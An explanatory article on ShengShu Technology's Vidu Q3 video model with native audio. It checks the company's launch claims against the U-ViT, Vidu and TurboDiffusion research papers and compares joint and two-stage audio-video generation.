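# Vidu Q3: ShengShu Technology's AI video model with native audio

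## What ShengShu announced in January 2026

ShengShu Technology, a Chinese company that sells its video models under the brand name Vidu, presented Vidu Q3 in January 2026. The AI model turns a text description or an uploaded picture into a video clip of up to 16 seconds, with speech, sound effects and music. For most of their history, AI video models had produced silent video, and users added sound afterwards with other tools.

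ShengShu announced the model on 30 January 2026 in a press release, *Vidu Showcases “China Speed” in Advancing AI Video Into Production* (2026), as part of a week of launches it called Global Creativity Week. Vidu Q3 was the lead product of four. The second, Vidu Q2 Reference-to-Video Pro, is a version of the company's previous model that takes references, which are images or clips showing what should appear in the new video. It accepts two clips and four images at once. The third, Reference Hub 2.0, is a library of more than 200 ready-made references in eight categories, from camera movement to mood. The fourth, Vidu Agent 1.0, plans and assembles a whole video from one request, and users can then upload their own music, remove the narration or edit the storyboard. The agent's version number is slightly confusing, because ShengShu calls it both "upgraded" and "1.0" in the same text and had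 already launched a Vidu Agent six weeks earlier, in *Vidu Launches One-Click AI Video Creation Agent to Redefine Ad Production* (2025).

It is unclear where Global Creativity Week took place. The release has a Singapore dateline but names no venue, and ShengShu also used Singapore datelines for ordinary product news, such as ShengShu Technology's *Vidu Launches Q2 "Reference-to-Video"* (2025). For the SXSW festival in March 2026, the company used an Austin dateline and named the city again in the first sentence of ShengShu Technology's *Vidu Unveils the World’s First AI Solution for Animated Series Production* (2026). Global Creativity Week may have happened in Singapore, or mostly online. Journalists also disagree about where the company is based. Carmona (2026) calls it "Singapore-based" in *ShengShu Technology launches ‘Vidu Claw’ AI CMO*, while Zhang (2025) describes it as Beijing-based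 in *China's ShengShu Updates AI Video Generator to Rival Sora, Veo*. The company did start in Beijing.

### The claims in the release

ShengShu's main claim, near the top of the release, is that Q3 is the "first long-form AI video model to deliver native audio and video generation", with both arriving in one output. Further down, the company narrows this to being first with "up to 16 seconds of native audio-video output in a single pass".

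Native audio is sound that the same model generates in the same run as the picture. A single pass is one request that returns one finished clip, without joining or extending shorter ones. ShengShu uses "long-form" for 16 seconds of video, whereas in film and television the term means many minutes.

The general claim is easier to refute than the narrower one. If a competitor had already sold a model that generated 12 seconds of video and sound together, the general claim would be false, provided 12 seconds counts as long-form, but the narrower claim could still be true. ShengShu did not quite claim to be "first with native audio".

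The release contains three more claims that need outside evidence:

- **The rank.** ShengShu reports that Q3 came first in China and second in the world in the rankings of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models. It does not state which of the tester's video leaderboards it means.
- **The references.** According to ShengShu, no video model before Q2 Reference-to-Video Pro let users employ "anything" as a reference. Its examples of "anything" are people, scenes, actions, expressions, effects and textures. This claim concerns the Q2 model, and Q3 could not take references at all when it launched.
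- **Production use.** The company presents the whole week as a move from experiments to everyday professional work. "Advanced AI only matters when it creates measurable productivity," in the words of its chief executive, Luo Yihang. The release offers user totals and customer names in support, which measure use rather than productivity.

### The company up to that point

A team from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded ShengShu in March 2023. Zhang says the team came from the university's Institute for AI Industry Research. Zhu Jun, the company's chief scientist, was deputy dean of a different Tsinghua body, the Institute for AI, according to the South China Morning Post. Another central figure is Bao Fan, who with Zhu and others wrote the 2023 paper on the type of neural network used in the first Vidu.

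Zhu presented that first Vidu on 27 April 2024 at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing. Vidu was China's response to Sora, the video model OpenAI had shown earlier that year but not released to the public. Xinhua's *China-developed text-to-video large AI model unveiled in Beijing* (2024) reported clips of 16 seconds in 1080p, the resolution of an ordinary high-definition television. ShengShu's technical paper, *Vidu* (2024), gives the same figures and adds that the model makes the 16 seconds in a single generation. The paper does not mention sound.

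So the clip length that ShengShu advertised in January 2026 was nearly two years old. The clips customers could buy in between were shorter. When the company opened Vidu to users worldwide later in 2024, it advertised a 4-second clip after a 30-second wait, according to TMTPost's *China-developed Text-to-video Large Model Launched for Global Users*. Vidu 2.0 followed in January 2025 and cut the wait to under 10 seconds. Two months later Luo, who had run the AI unit at ByteDance's cloud business Volcano Engine, replaced the co-founder Tang Jiayu as chief executive, and Tang became president, according to zhangxinyue (2025), in *Shengshu Technology Appoints Former ByteDance AI Executive as CEO*.

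ShengShu released Vidu Q2 in stages in autumn 2025, according to Vidu's *API Reference*, its change log for developers. Customers could use it to animate a still image from 24 September, and to generate video from text alone or up to seven reference images from 21 October. On 13 November ShengShu raised the maximum clip length to 10 seconds and added what it called direct audio and video output, in which the user supplies the characters and their lines. Vidu products could therefore already produce clips with speech before Q3, though it is unclear from the log whether one model made both the picture and the sound.

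In October, the business news service Yicai tested Vidu Q2 with a scene in which a chairman complains in Chinese about a burning battery and an American executive answers in English. The model matched the lips to both languages, but the voices were emotionally flat and worse than those of Google's Veo 3.1.

### What Vidu Q3 can do

ShengShu gives the technical limits of its models in Vidu's *Getting Started*, a page for developers. With the 2024 paper added for the first model, the family looks like this:

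| Model | Clip length | Highest resolution | Frames per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First Vidu (2024 paper) | up to 16 s | 1080p | not stated |
| Vidu 2.0 | 4 or 8 s | 1080p | 32 |
| Vidu Q1 | 5 s | 1080p | 24 |
| Vidu Q2 | 1–10 s | 1080p | 24 |
| Vidu Q3 Pro and Turbo | 1–16 s | 1080p | 24 |

Q3 Pro is the high-quality version. Q3 Turbo has the same limits. It returns clips sooner, according to *Vidu Q3 Turbo*, a page from Cloudflare, which resells access. Only Pro existed at the time of the announcement. It appeared in Vidu's change log on 27 January, three days before the press release, and Turbo followed on 11 February.

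The sound, which is on by default, can include dialogue, voiceover, effects and music, and several characters can talk to each other. According to Cloudflare's *Vidu Q3 Pro*, users can turn the sound off, write a prompt of up to 5,000 characters, and choose among five picture shapes, including vertical and square. *Vidu Q3 Pro Text To Video*, from another reseller, WaveSpeedAI, lists a few more settings: a general or anime style, the amount of movement in the frame, and a separate switch for background music. ShengShu also advertises that the model can draw readable text, such as a shop sign, as part of the picture.

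On several points the published descriptions conflict, or one of them is much vaguer than another.

The clearest discrepancy is in resolution. WaveSpeedAI's *Vidu Q3 Image To Video Pro* lists output up to 4K, which has four times the pixels of 1080p, ShengShu's own limit for Q3. The 4K videos are probably upscaled after generation, since Vidu lists a separate tool that raises finished videos to 2K or 4K.

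In the press release the voices are "multilingual". On Vidu's product page that comes down to English, Japanese and Chinese.

The same product page advertises frame-level control of the camera, but neither reseller lists a camera setting. A user who wants a slow zoom has to ask for it in the prompt, and the precision of the zoom depends on how well the model follows written instructions. The developer page also lists "intelligent mirror cutting" as a Q3 feature. This looks like a literal translation of a Chinese phrase for switching between shots, so the feature is presumably automatic cuts within a clip.

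Vidu's table for developers doesn't list reference-to-video for Q3, but the change log shows it was added on 13 April 2026. The table is probably out of date, since its introductory sentence doesn't mention Q3.

### How a video diffusion model works

A user might enter the prompt *A baker sets a tray of bread on the counter and tells a customer, "Careful, it's still hot."* Vidu and most of its competitors turn such a prompt into video by diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture, a video or a sound remains. ShengShu described its version for silent video in the 2024 paper.

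The first problem is size. Sixteen seconds at 24 frames per second make 384 frames. Each 1080p frame has about 2 million pixels, and each pixel needs three numbers for its colour, so the bakery clip contains roughly 2.4 billion numbers. Most of them are redundant. For example, the wall behind the baker hardly changes from one frame to the next. A network called an autoencoder uses this redundancy to compress the video. Its encoder turns video into a much smaller block of numbers, called the latent, and its decoder turns a latent back into video. The diffusion process operates only on latents.

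The model then cuts the latent into small blocks, each covering a patch of the picture over a short stretch of time. Each block becomes a token, the unit that a transformer handles. A transformer is a neural network in which every token can draw on every other through an operation called attention. The words of the prompt become tokens too. The baker keeps the same face because the tokens for the face in second 12 can draw on those in second 2 and on the word "baker".

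Attention also makes long clips computationally demanding. The *Vidu* paper gives no compression ratios, but suppose the encoder shrinks height and width by a factor of eight and time by a factor of four, which is common in the field, and each token covers two by two positions of the latent. The bakery clip then comes to about 780,000 tokens. If every token draws on every other, each layer has about 600 billion pairs. A clip twice as long has twice the tokens and four times the pairs. Real systems use shortcuts, but there is still reason to keep clips short.

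To train the network, engineers take the latent of a real video, *x*₀, and mix in random noise *ε*:

*x*ₜ = *a*ₜ*x*₀ + *b*ₜ*ε*

Here *t* is the noise level. As it rises, *a*ₜ shrinks and *b*ₜ grows, until almost nothing of the video is left. The network receives the noisy latent *x*ₜ, the level *t* and a caption of the video, and predicts the noise *ε*. Training adjusts the network to minimize the squared difference between the predicted and true noise over a vast number of videos. To separate noise from a half-hidden loaf, the network must learn what loaves look like and how they move when someone puts down a tray.

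Generation runs the other way. There is no bakery video yet, so the model begins with pure noise in the shape of a 16-second latent. It estimates the noise in it, given the prompt, removes part of that and repeats. The early steps settle the rough layout, with a counter and two figures, and the later ones fill in crust, fingers and lips. To keep the result close to the prompt, many diffusion models make two estimates at each step, one with the prompt (*p*) and one without it (*u*), and then use

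*u* + *w*(*p* − *u*)

with a weight *w* above 1, which exaggerates whatever difference the prompt makes. A high weight gives a more obedient clip, often at some cost in variety and naturalness. When the last step is done, the decoder turns the clean latent into frames.

Before these steps, the first Vidu also rewrites the user's prompt to make it more like the captions it was trained on. The one sentence about the baker might become a paragraph describing the light, the shop and the camera.

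In a single pass, the model generates all 384 frames together from the same noise. ShengShu also sells an add-on that extends a short clip by one to seven seconds. An extension that starts from only the last moments of a clip can be inconsistent with what came before. For example, if the customer has stepped out of view by then, they may look like a different person when they return.

### Text, image and reference

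The bakery scene is an example of text-to-video, in which the model works from a written prompt alone. Vidu's change log for 27 January calls this mode "Wensheng", an untranslated Chinese abbreviation, and pairs it with "Tusheng", or image-to-video. For image-to-video, the user supplies the opening picture, such as a photograph of the baker behind the counter, and the model generates the movement that follows. Since 11 February, Q3 users have also been able to supply the final picture, and the model fills in the video between the two.

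Reference-to-video is looser because none of the uploaded material has to appear as a frame of the result. The user might upload a portrait of the baker, a picture of an empty shop and a clip of somebody setting down a tray. The model must take the baker's face from the portrait without the background, and the movement from the clip without the person performing it.

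## The published research behind Vidu

ShengShu appears not to have published a technical report on Vidu Q3. In its January press release, the company says little about the design except that Q3 "integrates sound and visuals directly at the model level". The network's size, the training data, the number of denoising steps and how the model represents sound are all unknown. ByteDance has published more about its competing Seedance models. *Beyond Co-Generation* (2026), an academic paper on models that produce picture and sound together, cites one paper on Seedance 1.5 pro and another on Seedance 2.0.

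Outsiders therefore have to infer Q3's design from three earlier papers by researchers at Tsinghua and ShengShu: U-ViT (2022), Vidu (2024) and TurboDiffusion (2025). None of them covers sound. The inference is also uncertain because ShengShu never states that Q3 still uses U-ViT. In the January release, the company mentions "its earlier U-ViT architecture", which could mean that the architecture is old or that ShengShu has replaced it.

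### U-ViT

In 2022, diffusion models usually estimated noise with a U-Net. Each layer of a U-Net combines only neighbouring points of the image, so the network connects distant parts by shrinking the image in stages and then enlarging it again. Shrinking loses detail, so long skip connections carry detail from each shrinking stage directly to the matching enlarging stage.

Bao, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *All are Worth Words*, replaced the U-Net with a transformer called U-ViT. They kept the long skip connections and dropped the shrinking and enlarging. For a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, the network works like this:

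1. An autoencoder, taken from the image model Stable Diffusion, compresses the picture to a latent of 32 by 32 positions, to which the training procedure adds noise.
2. The network cuts the noisy latent into patches. With patches of 2 by 2 positions there are 256 of them, and each becomes a token. A learned vector added to each token marks where its patch belongs. When the researchers left these markers out, the model produced no meaningful images.
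3. The noise level, which the paper calls time, becomes one more token. The condition becomes a token too, for example the category "golden retriever". That makes 258 tokens. If the condition is a sentence, it becomes a whole series of tokens.
4. All the tokens pass through the transformer's layers. In a version with 21 layers, long skip connections run from layer 1 to layer 21, from layer 2 to layer 20, and so on around the middle layer.
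5. The network turns the patch tokens back into patches of predicted noise. A small convolution, an operation on neighbouring points, then cleans up artifacts.

At the end of each long skip connection, every token has a vector *h*ₘ from the main path and a vector *h*ₛ from the early layer. U-ViT places them end to end and multiplies the result by a learned matrix. Bao and colleagues compared this with four alternatives on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, and it gave the best images. Adding *h*ₘ and *h*ₛ was no better than having no long skip connection, while the two alternatives that combined addition with a learned matrix did help. Addition alone probably doesn't help because every transformer layer adds its result to its input, so *h*ₘ already includes *h*ₛ in its sum. Adding *h*ₛ again changes little, whereas a learned matrix can separate the two.

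Removing the connections also worsened results on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Bao and colleagues call the connections "crucial". They explain that the network needs fine detail to predict noise at every point, and that without the connections it would have to preserve this detail through all its layers.

#### Measuring image quality with FID

The paper measures image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. A separate network trained to recognize objects turns each picture into a list of numbers describing its content. FID compares these lists for a large set of real pictures and a large set of generated ones, usually 50,000:

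FID = ‖*μ*₁ − *μ*₂‖² + Tr(*Σ*₁ + *Σ*₂ − 2(*Σ*₁*Σ*₂)^½)

Here *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ are the averages of the two sets, *Σ*₁ and *Σ*₂ describe how the numbers vary together within each set, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. A lower score is better, and 0 means that the two sets have the same averages and the same variation. A model that produces only beautiful pictures of dogs would get a poor score on ImageNet. FID does not measure whether a picture matches its prompt, and it does not measure movement or sound.

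These are some of U-ViT's results, with the sizes of the networks in millions of parameters (M) where the paper gives them:

| Test | U-ViT | U-Net for comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, 256 by 256, in latents | 2.29 | 3.60 (400M) |
| Text to image, in latents | 5.95 (45M) | 7.32 (53M) |
| CIFAR-10, in pixels | 3.11 (44M) | 3.17 (36M) |
| ImageNet, 64 by 64, in pixels | 4.26 (287M) | 2.07 (296M) |

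The text-to-image result is the fairest comparison, because the researchers trained both models themselves and changed only the network. For the prompt "a baseball player swinging a bat at a ball", the U-Net's image showed neither the bat nor the ball. The small U-ViT's image included the ball, and a slightly deeper U-ViT's included both. Bao and colleagues suspect that this is because text and image tokens interact in every layer of U-ViT, and less often in a U-Net.

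In the last row, U-ViT does clearly worse than a U-Net of about the same size, so the paper's description of U-ViT as "comparable if not superior" is slightly overstated. This matters less for Vidu, which works in latent space, where U-ViT did best.

### Whether U-ViT "pioneered" the diffusion transformer

According to the January release, U-ViT "pioneered the integration of diffusion and transformer frameworks". The obvious other candidate is the Diffusion Transformer, or DiT. Bao and colleagues posted the U-ViT paper in September 2022, three months before *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) presented DiT. DiT also cuts a noisy latent into patches and passes them through a transformer, and it reached an FID of 2.27 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels.

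U-ViT was therefore earlier than DiT, but it is less clear whether its results were better. An earlier version of the U-ViT paper reported an FID of 3.40 on the same test, and the 2.29 came from a larger model in a revision. The difference between 2.29 and DiT's 2.27 is too small to matter, and Peebles and Xie warn that FID is sensitive to small implementation details. Their paper does not cite U-ViT, so the two groups may well have worked independently.

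However, neither group was the first to combine diffusion with a transformer. Bao and colleagues discuss several predecessors, including GenViT, which used a small vision transformer for image diffusion but had a poor FID of 20.20 on CIFAR-10, and VQ-Diffusion, which used a transformer to denoise images encoded as discrete symbols. ShengShu's claim holds if "pioneered" means that U-ViT was among the first transformers to match U-Nets at image diffusion, but not if it means that nobody had combined the two before.

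The researchers developed the idea at Tsinghua, Renmin University of China and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence before ShengShu was founded in March 2023. Bao and Zhu later brought it to the company.

The company adds that U-ViT laid "an early foundation for modern video generation models". This is true of the first Vidu, but Sora more likely builds on DiT, since Peebles, who co-wrote the DiT paper, later co-wrote OpenAI's report on Sora.

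#### Where the two papers disagree

Peebles and Xie's DiT has no long skip connections, yet it matched U-ViT's best score, so the connections can't be crucial for diffusion transformers in general. They may reduce the amount of training needed. DiT's best model trained for 7 million steps of 256 images each, or about 1.8 billion images counting repeats. U-ViT's largest model trained for 500,000 steps, or about 0.5 billion images if Bao and colleagues kept the 1,024 images per step of their earlier version. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two models differ in other ways too.

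The papers also reach opposite conclusions on how to give the network the noise level. Bao and colleagues found that an extra token worked better than adaptive layer normalization, in which the noise level determines how each layer rescales and shifts every token. Peebles and Xie found that a version of adaptive normalization nearly halved the FID they got with extra tokens. In their version, every block of the network passes its input through unchanged at the start of training. Bao and colleagues didn't test that variant, so both findings can be right.

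DiT added a careful study of scale. Peebles and Xie trained 12 models with different network sizes and patch sizes, and the FID fell steadily as the computation per image rose. It made little difference whether the extra computation came from a bigger network or from smaller patches, which mean more tokens. More denoising steps could not make up for a small network. One model used 1,000 steps and five times as much computation per image as a larger model with 128 steps, but its images were still worse (an FID of 25.9 against 23.7). Scaling this way is expensive for a video company, since a clip has vastly more tokens than a picture.

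### The first Vidu paper

*Vidu* makes a small change to U-ViT's design. It adds time as a third dimension of the patches but keeps the same kinds of token and the same long skip connections. A transformer accepts any number of tokens, so one network can handle clips of different lengths, and even a still image as a one-frame video. Training covered a mix of lengths. By contrast, the paper describes earlier video models built on U-Nets as tied to a single short duration, such as 4 seconds.

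Training also required a description of every video, too many for people to write. The researchers first trained a captioning model to describe what happens over time in a video, then used it to label the entire training set. The captions limit what the video model can learn from words. If they rarely mention a camera movement, for example, the model has few examples connecting the words for that movement with what it looks like.

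The paper's examples of camera movement show that Vidu could produce a zoom, a pan and a dolly shot (in which the whole camera moves), but not whether users could request them, because none of the three prompts asks for camera movement. The prompt for the zoom is just "A large sailing ship sails slowly through the fog." A few prompts elsewhere in the paper do ask for camera movement, including one in which the camera pans around a red car stuck in snow. The same question about user control applies to the "cinematic camera control" that ShengShu advertises for Q3.

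The researchers also tested three kinds of control, all at the lower resolution of 512. Vidu could turn a line drawing of a scene's edges into a video, continue from one or more given frames, and learn a particular subject. To teach it a subject, the researchers trained the model further on a few still pictures of a dog, paired with a special symbol, and then generated videos of that dog eating from a bowl. This was an early form of the reference features that ShengShu later sold, although it required extra training for each subject.

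#### What the paper did not measure

The paper reports no scores, whether from FID, an equivalent measure for video, or a vote by human viewers. It also omits the number of parameters, the amount of training data, the hardware and the time needed to generate a clip.

The Vidu paper's evidence for quality consists of still frames from example videos. It does not report how many attempts each example took, so it is hard to tell typical results from lucky ones. The U-ViT paper, which Bao and Zhu also co-wrote, does label its pictures as selected or random.

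To compare Vidu with Sora, the researchers ran Vidu on two prompts from OpenAI's demonstrations, one with a stack of old televisions and one with a white SUV on a dirt road, and printed frames from both models side by side. They conclude in the main text that Vidu is comparable "to some extent", but in the abstract they call it "on par with Sora". Two prompts can't support the stronger wording, and the researchers couldn't run more of their own because Sora was not open to the public. They acknowledge occasional flaws in details and say that some interactions between subjects break the laws of physics.

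#### Sixteen seconds in one pass

The claim that Vidu could make 16 seconds of 1080p video "in a single generation" is plausible, because a transformer trained on clips of up to 16 seconds can generate clips of that length directly. The paper describes no joining of shorter clips and no separate upscaling. It presents the continuation of existing frames as a side experiment at lower resolution, so the long clips were probably not made that way. The claim is hard to verify from the paper, though, because the only example labelled as 16 seconds long, a person in a space suit examining plants, appears as a row of stills.

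Before Vidu Q2, the clips on sale were at most 8 seconds long, shorter than the research model could generate, probably mostly because of computing costs. ShengShu later reported that its model used to take about 15 minutes to generate an 8-second clip in 1080p. Doubling the length to 16 seconds would have increased that to at least half an hour, or to about an hour if attention took up nearly all of the time.

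### TurboDiffusion

In December 2025, ShengShu and Tsinghua's TSAIL Lab published *TurboDiffusion* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which combines several methods for speeding up an existing video model. Zhu Jun, ShengShu's chief scientist, is the corresponding author, and the team also included researchers from the University of California, Berkeley. The code is public.

#### Fewer steps

Most of the gain comes from distillation, which trains a new "student" model to reproduce the results of the original "teacher" model in far fewer steps. An ordinary diffusion model can't skip steps this way because its early steps determine only the rough layout.

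TurboDiffusion uses a distillation method called rCM, which builds on consistency training. The teacher model's steps trace a path from noise to a finished video. Training takes two neighbouring points on this path and adjusts the student model until it predicts the same finished video from both. This is easy near the end of the path, where little noise is left. The agreement then spreads backwards, point by point, until the student can jump from pure noise to a nearly finished video. Consistency training alone tends to blur fine detail, so rCM adds a second training signal that keeps the student's videos statistically close to the teacher's.

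The number of steps falls from 100 to 3 or 4. The figure of 100 probably comes from 50 steps with two estimates each, one with the prompt and one without.

#### Cheaper attention

In attention, every token has a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. Multiplying one token's query by another's key gives a score, which determines how much the second token's value contributes to the first token's output. TurboDiffusion speeds up this process in two ways that can work at the same time.

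SageAttention uses less precise numbers, which graphics cards can multiply faster. Sparse-Linear Attention computes the full score only for the most important tenth of the pairs and covers the rest with linear attention, a rough approximation. Linear attention sums up the keys and values of all tokens and uses the same summary for every query, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens rather than its square. The 16-second bakery clip had about 600 billion pairs per layer under the earlier assumptions, so about 60 billion exact scores would remain. An existing model needs some further training to adapt to Sparse-Linear Attention.

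The researchers train the sparse version and the distilled version separately, starting from the same original model. They then add both sets of changes to the original parameters:

*θ* = *θ*₀ + *Δ*ₛₚₐᵣₛₑ + *Δ*ₛₜₑₚₛ

It is slightly surprising that this works, since neither set of changes has been trained in the presence of the other.

#### Low-precision layers

The remaining large calculations multiply tokens by the network's stored parameters. TurboDiffusion rounds both to 8-bit whole numbers, from −128 to 127. Each block of 128 by 128 parameters shares one scale. If the largest parameter in a block is 0.635, the scale can be 0.005, and a parameter of 0.123 becomes the whole number 25, which stands for 0.125. The rounding error is small, and the model takes up about half as much memory.

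#### Each method's share

Zhang and colleagues break down the speed-up for one model, the version of Wan 2.1 with 14 billion parameters. Wan is a family of open video models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The task was a 5-second clip at 720p on a single RTX 5090, a graphics card sold mainly to gamers:

| Change | Seconds per clip | Speed-up from this change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, partly kept in the computer's main memory | 4,767 | |
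| Whole model on the graphics card | 3,182 | 1.5 times |
| 8-bit layers and faster normalization | 2,783 | 1.14 times |
| Distillation to a few steps | 84 | 33.3 times |
| Low-precision and sparse attention | 24 | 3.45 times |

The 3,182 seconds are hypothetical because the original model doesn't fit on the card. The 8-bit layers shrink it enough to fit, so they contribute to both the 1.5-times and the 1.14-times speedups, and the 1.14 figure alone understates their benefit.

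Attention accounts for 60 of the last 84 seconds, so it took up at least 70 percent of the time once the number of steps had been cut. In announcing TurboDiffusion, ShengShu Technology (2025) credits sparse attention with a further speed-up of 17 to 20 times on top of SageAttention. That figure can only refer to the attention operation alone, because the two methods together sped up the whole model 3.45 times.

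The same announcement describes all four core techniques as "independently developed" by the Tsinghua lab and ShengShu. But for rCM, which contributes by far the most, it links to code kept by Nvidia's research division. Zheng, a co-first author of TurboDiffusion, is also the first author of the rCM paper, so rCM would be better described as joint work with Nvidia.

#### Whether the 200 times applies to Vidu

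The January release repeats that TurboDiffusion accelerates generation "up to 200 times" and doesn't mention which model this refers to. In the paper, every measurement is on Wan. FastVideo, an existing open tool for the same purpose, serves as a second point of comparison. All the clips are 5 seconds long:

| Model | Original | FastVideo | TurboDiffusion | Speed-up over original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
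| Wan 2.1, 1.3 billion parameters, 480p | 184 s | 5.3 s | 1.9 s | 97 times |
| Wan 2.1, 14 billion, 480p | 1,676 s | 26.3 s | 9.9 s | 170 times |
| Wan 2.1, 14 billion, 720p | 4,767 s | 72.6 s | 24 s | 199 times |
| Wan 2.2, image-to-video, 720p | 4,549 s | not available | 38 s | 120 times |

The 200-fold speedup was measured, but it is the largest of four, and the baseline is an unaccelerated model running on a card too small for it. TurboDiffusion is about three times as fast as FastVideo. The times also exclude reading the prompt and decoding the latent into frames. This omission could matter when the rest takes 1.9 seconds, though it hardly matters when the rest takes 24 seconds.

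The measurements used 3 steps, but Zhang and colleagues recommend 4 for consistently the best quality. A fourth step would raise the 24 seconds to roughly 32 and lower the speed-up to about 150 times. To support their claim that quality stays comparable, they again show rows of still frames, without scores or votes. Viewers can check colours and shapes in those frames, but not whether the movement has suffered.

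The only figure for Vidu itself comes from ShengShu Technology, which reports that the time to generate an 8-second 1080p clip fell from around 900 seconds to about 8, making it roughly 110 times faster. The company doesn't name the hardware or the version of Vidu. Customers can't have been waiting 900 seconds, since ShengShu had advertised waits of under 10 seconds for Vidu 2.0 almost a year before. That figure is probably the model's time with all acceleration switched off. The improvement users noticed must have been far smaller than 110 times.

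It is unclear whether Q3 uses TurboDiffusion. The timing would fit, as ShengShu released Q3 about six weeks after the paper. Q3 Turbo, the faster version that followed in February, could plausibly be a model distilled to a few steps, but the company has not confirmed this. Distilling Q3 would also be harder than distilling Wan 2.1, which makes silent video, because the distilled model would have to preserve the sound and keep it in sync with the picture.

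## Native audio: generating sound and picture together

ShengShu's research papers cover only silent video, so the best guide to how Vidu Q3 may generate sound is the research on competing models.

A model with native audio generates sound and picture in the same run. In dubbing, by contrast, an actor or a speech model supplies voices for a picture that already exists. A video-to-audio model takes a finished silent clip and generates sound to fit it. Researchers often call these Foley models, after the film craft of recording footsteps and other effects to match a picture. The survey *Joint and Cross-Modal Video-Audio Generation and Editing* (Sharma, Navuluru and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with the prompt "footsteps on gravel". A joint model generates both the scene and the footsteps, while a video-to-audio model needs a silent video of somebody walking on gravel and adds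 only the sound.

A company could also put a silent video model and a video-to-audio model behind one button. The user would write one prompt and get one file with sound, but this would not be native audio. Vidu's description of Q3's clips as "ready to publish without extra sound stitching" would fit such a product too. On the same page, Vidu also says that picture, speech, effects and music are "generated together for tight timing". This describes how the model works, and would be false if a second model added the sound.

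Joint generation is older than the products. MM-Diffusion, a research model from December 2022, linked two U-Nets, one for picture and one for sound. Meta's Movie Gen (2024) still worked in two stages. Google's Veo 3 brought joint generation to a wide public in 2025, followed by OpenAI's Sora 2. *Omni-Judge* (2026), a paper on automatically grading jointly generated clips, calls Veo 3 and Sora 2 "a major departure" from earlier systems.

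### What an outsider can tell from the clips

A single clip is very weak evidence of whether one model generated the sound and picture together. If the baker's lips match her words, one model may have made both, or a second model may have fitted the voice to the lips unusually well. A mismatch is no more informative, because joint models also make mistakes.

*Beyond Co-Generation* describes a more revealing test, which uses many clips generated from the same vague prompt. Two networks that never exchanged information could still produce a matching clip from "A person is playing a guitar", since both would follow the prompt, but given "A person is playing a musical instrument", they would often choose different instruments. The researchers generated 100 clips per prompt with each of four open models. They used one classifier to identify the instrument in the picture and another to identify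 it in the sound, then counted how often the two agreed. They ran similar tests with animals and human speakers.

For comparison, the researchers also paired the sound of each clip with the picture of another clip from the same prompt. With the vaguest prompts, most of the models did barely better than these random pairs. All four are joint models, so generating sound and picture in the same run does not guarantee that the two agree.

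This test can show that sound and picture are nearly independent, but it can't distinguish a joint model from a two-stage system. A video-to-audio model given a picture of a violin will probably produce violin sounds, so a two-stage system might well score higher than these four models.

Generating the same clip with and without sound would be a more informative test for Q3. If a tester could start both runs from the same random noise and the pictures were identical, the sound could not have influenced the picture. Different pictures would be weaker evidence that it had, because the service might use a different model for silent clips.

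### Why two stages could work in theory

For any prompt, the probability of a particular combination of video and audio splits into two factors:

*p*(video, audio | prompt) = *p*(video | prompt) × *p*(audio | video, prompt)

This is the chain rule of probability, which is exact. The right-hand side describes a two-stage system that first draws a video and then a soundtrack to suit it. If both stages were perfect, the clips would have the same distribution as those from a perfect joint model.

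Suppose the prompt mentions only "a musical instrument" and the right mixture is 70 percent guitars and 30 percent violins. The first stage shows a guitar in 70 percent of the clips and a violin in the rest. The second stage adds guitar music to the guitar clips and violin music to the violin clips, so the sound matches the picture in every clip and the mixture is right.

Two models that each receive only the prompt would do much worse. They follow a different formula:

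*p*(video | prompt) × *p*(audio | prompt)

Picture and sound would now agree by chance in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent of clips. Sharma and colleagues point out that this kind of model generally can't make sound and picture match any better than the prompt already ensures. The random pairs in the vague-prompt test show how often sound and picture agree by chance.

So joint models have no mathematical advantage over two-stage systems, and the case for them depends on how hard each factor is to learn.

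### A spoken line

The line "Careful, it's still hot" has five syllables and takes about a second and a half to say, with a short pause after the first word. The baker's lower lip has to touch her upper teeth for the "f" in "careful", and her jaw has to drop for "hot".

In a two-stage system, the video model has to get all this right without any sound. This is possible in principle, because real videos of people talking contain the right lip movements. But a silent model learns from frames and captions. If the captions rarely quote what people say, the model has little chance to connect particular words with particular mouth shapes, and it will probably learn generic mouth movements instead.

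Suppose the video model gives the baker 0.9 seconds of mouth movement, with three openings. The video-to-audio model then has to fit five syllables to that picture. It can rush the line, let the voice continue after the mouth has closed, or drop a word. All three sound wrong, and the model can't lengthen the mouth movement because the picture is already complete.

A joint model sets the timing while the sound and picture both still contain noise. If the line takes 1.5 seconds to say, the partly formed speech can lengthen the mouth movement. If the baker turns away from the camera after one second, the partly formed picture can make the line start earlier.

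The chain rule also allows the opposite order, with the sound first:

*p*(video, audio | prompt) = *p*(audio | prompt) × *p*(video | audio, prompt)

A speech model could generate the whole line first, and a video model could then animate the baker's face to fit. Several systems for talking portraits work this way, and it solves the timing of the words. But the thud of the tray on the counter must also coincide with the baker's movement, and the soundtrack would fix the moment of the thud before there is any movement. I think the best argument for joint generation is that in a scene with both speech and visible actions, the picture depends on the sound and the sound depends on the picture, so generating either one first loses some of the coordination between them.

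A two-stage system loses less when the sound has no visible source, such as traffic outside the shop, because the picture hardly needs to match it. Two stages also let a user keep a picture they like and try another soundtrack, and the video model can learn from silent footage.

#### A comparison of the two approaches

*MSAVBench* (Wei, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared joint models with two-stage systems on 286 scripts averaging 7.7 shots each. The two-stage systems combined a silent video model with HunyuanVideo-Foley, a video-to-audio model. It measured speech by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the script. If the baker says only "Careful, it's hot", one of the script's four words is missing and the rate is 0.25. Extra words can push the rate above 1.

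These are some of the results. For the timing offset and the word error rate, lower is better.

| System | Lip sync | Timing offset | Word error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seedance 2.0 (joint) | 1.52 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Sora 2 (joint) | 1.87 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Wan 2.7 (joint) | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| JavisDiT++ (joint, open) | 0.59 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
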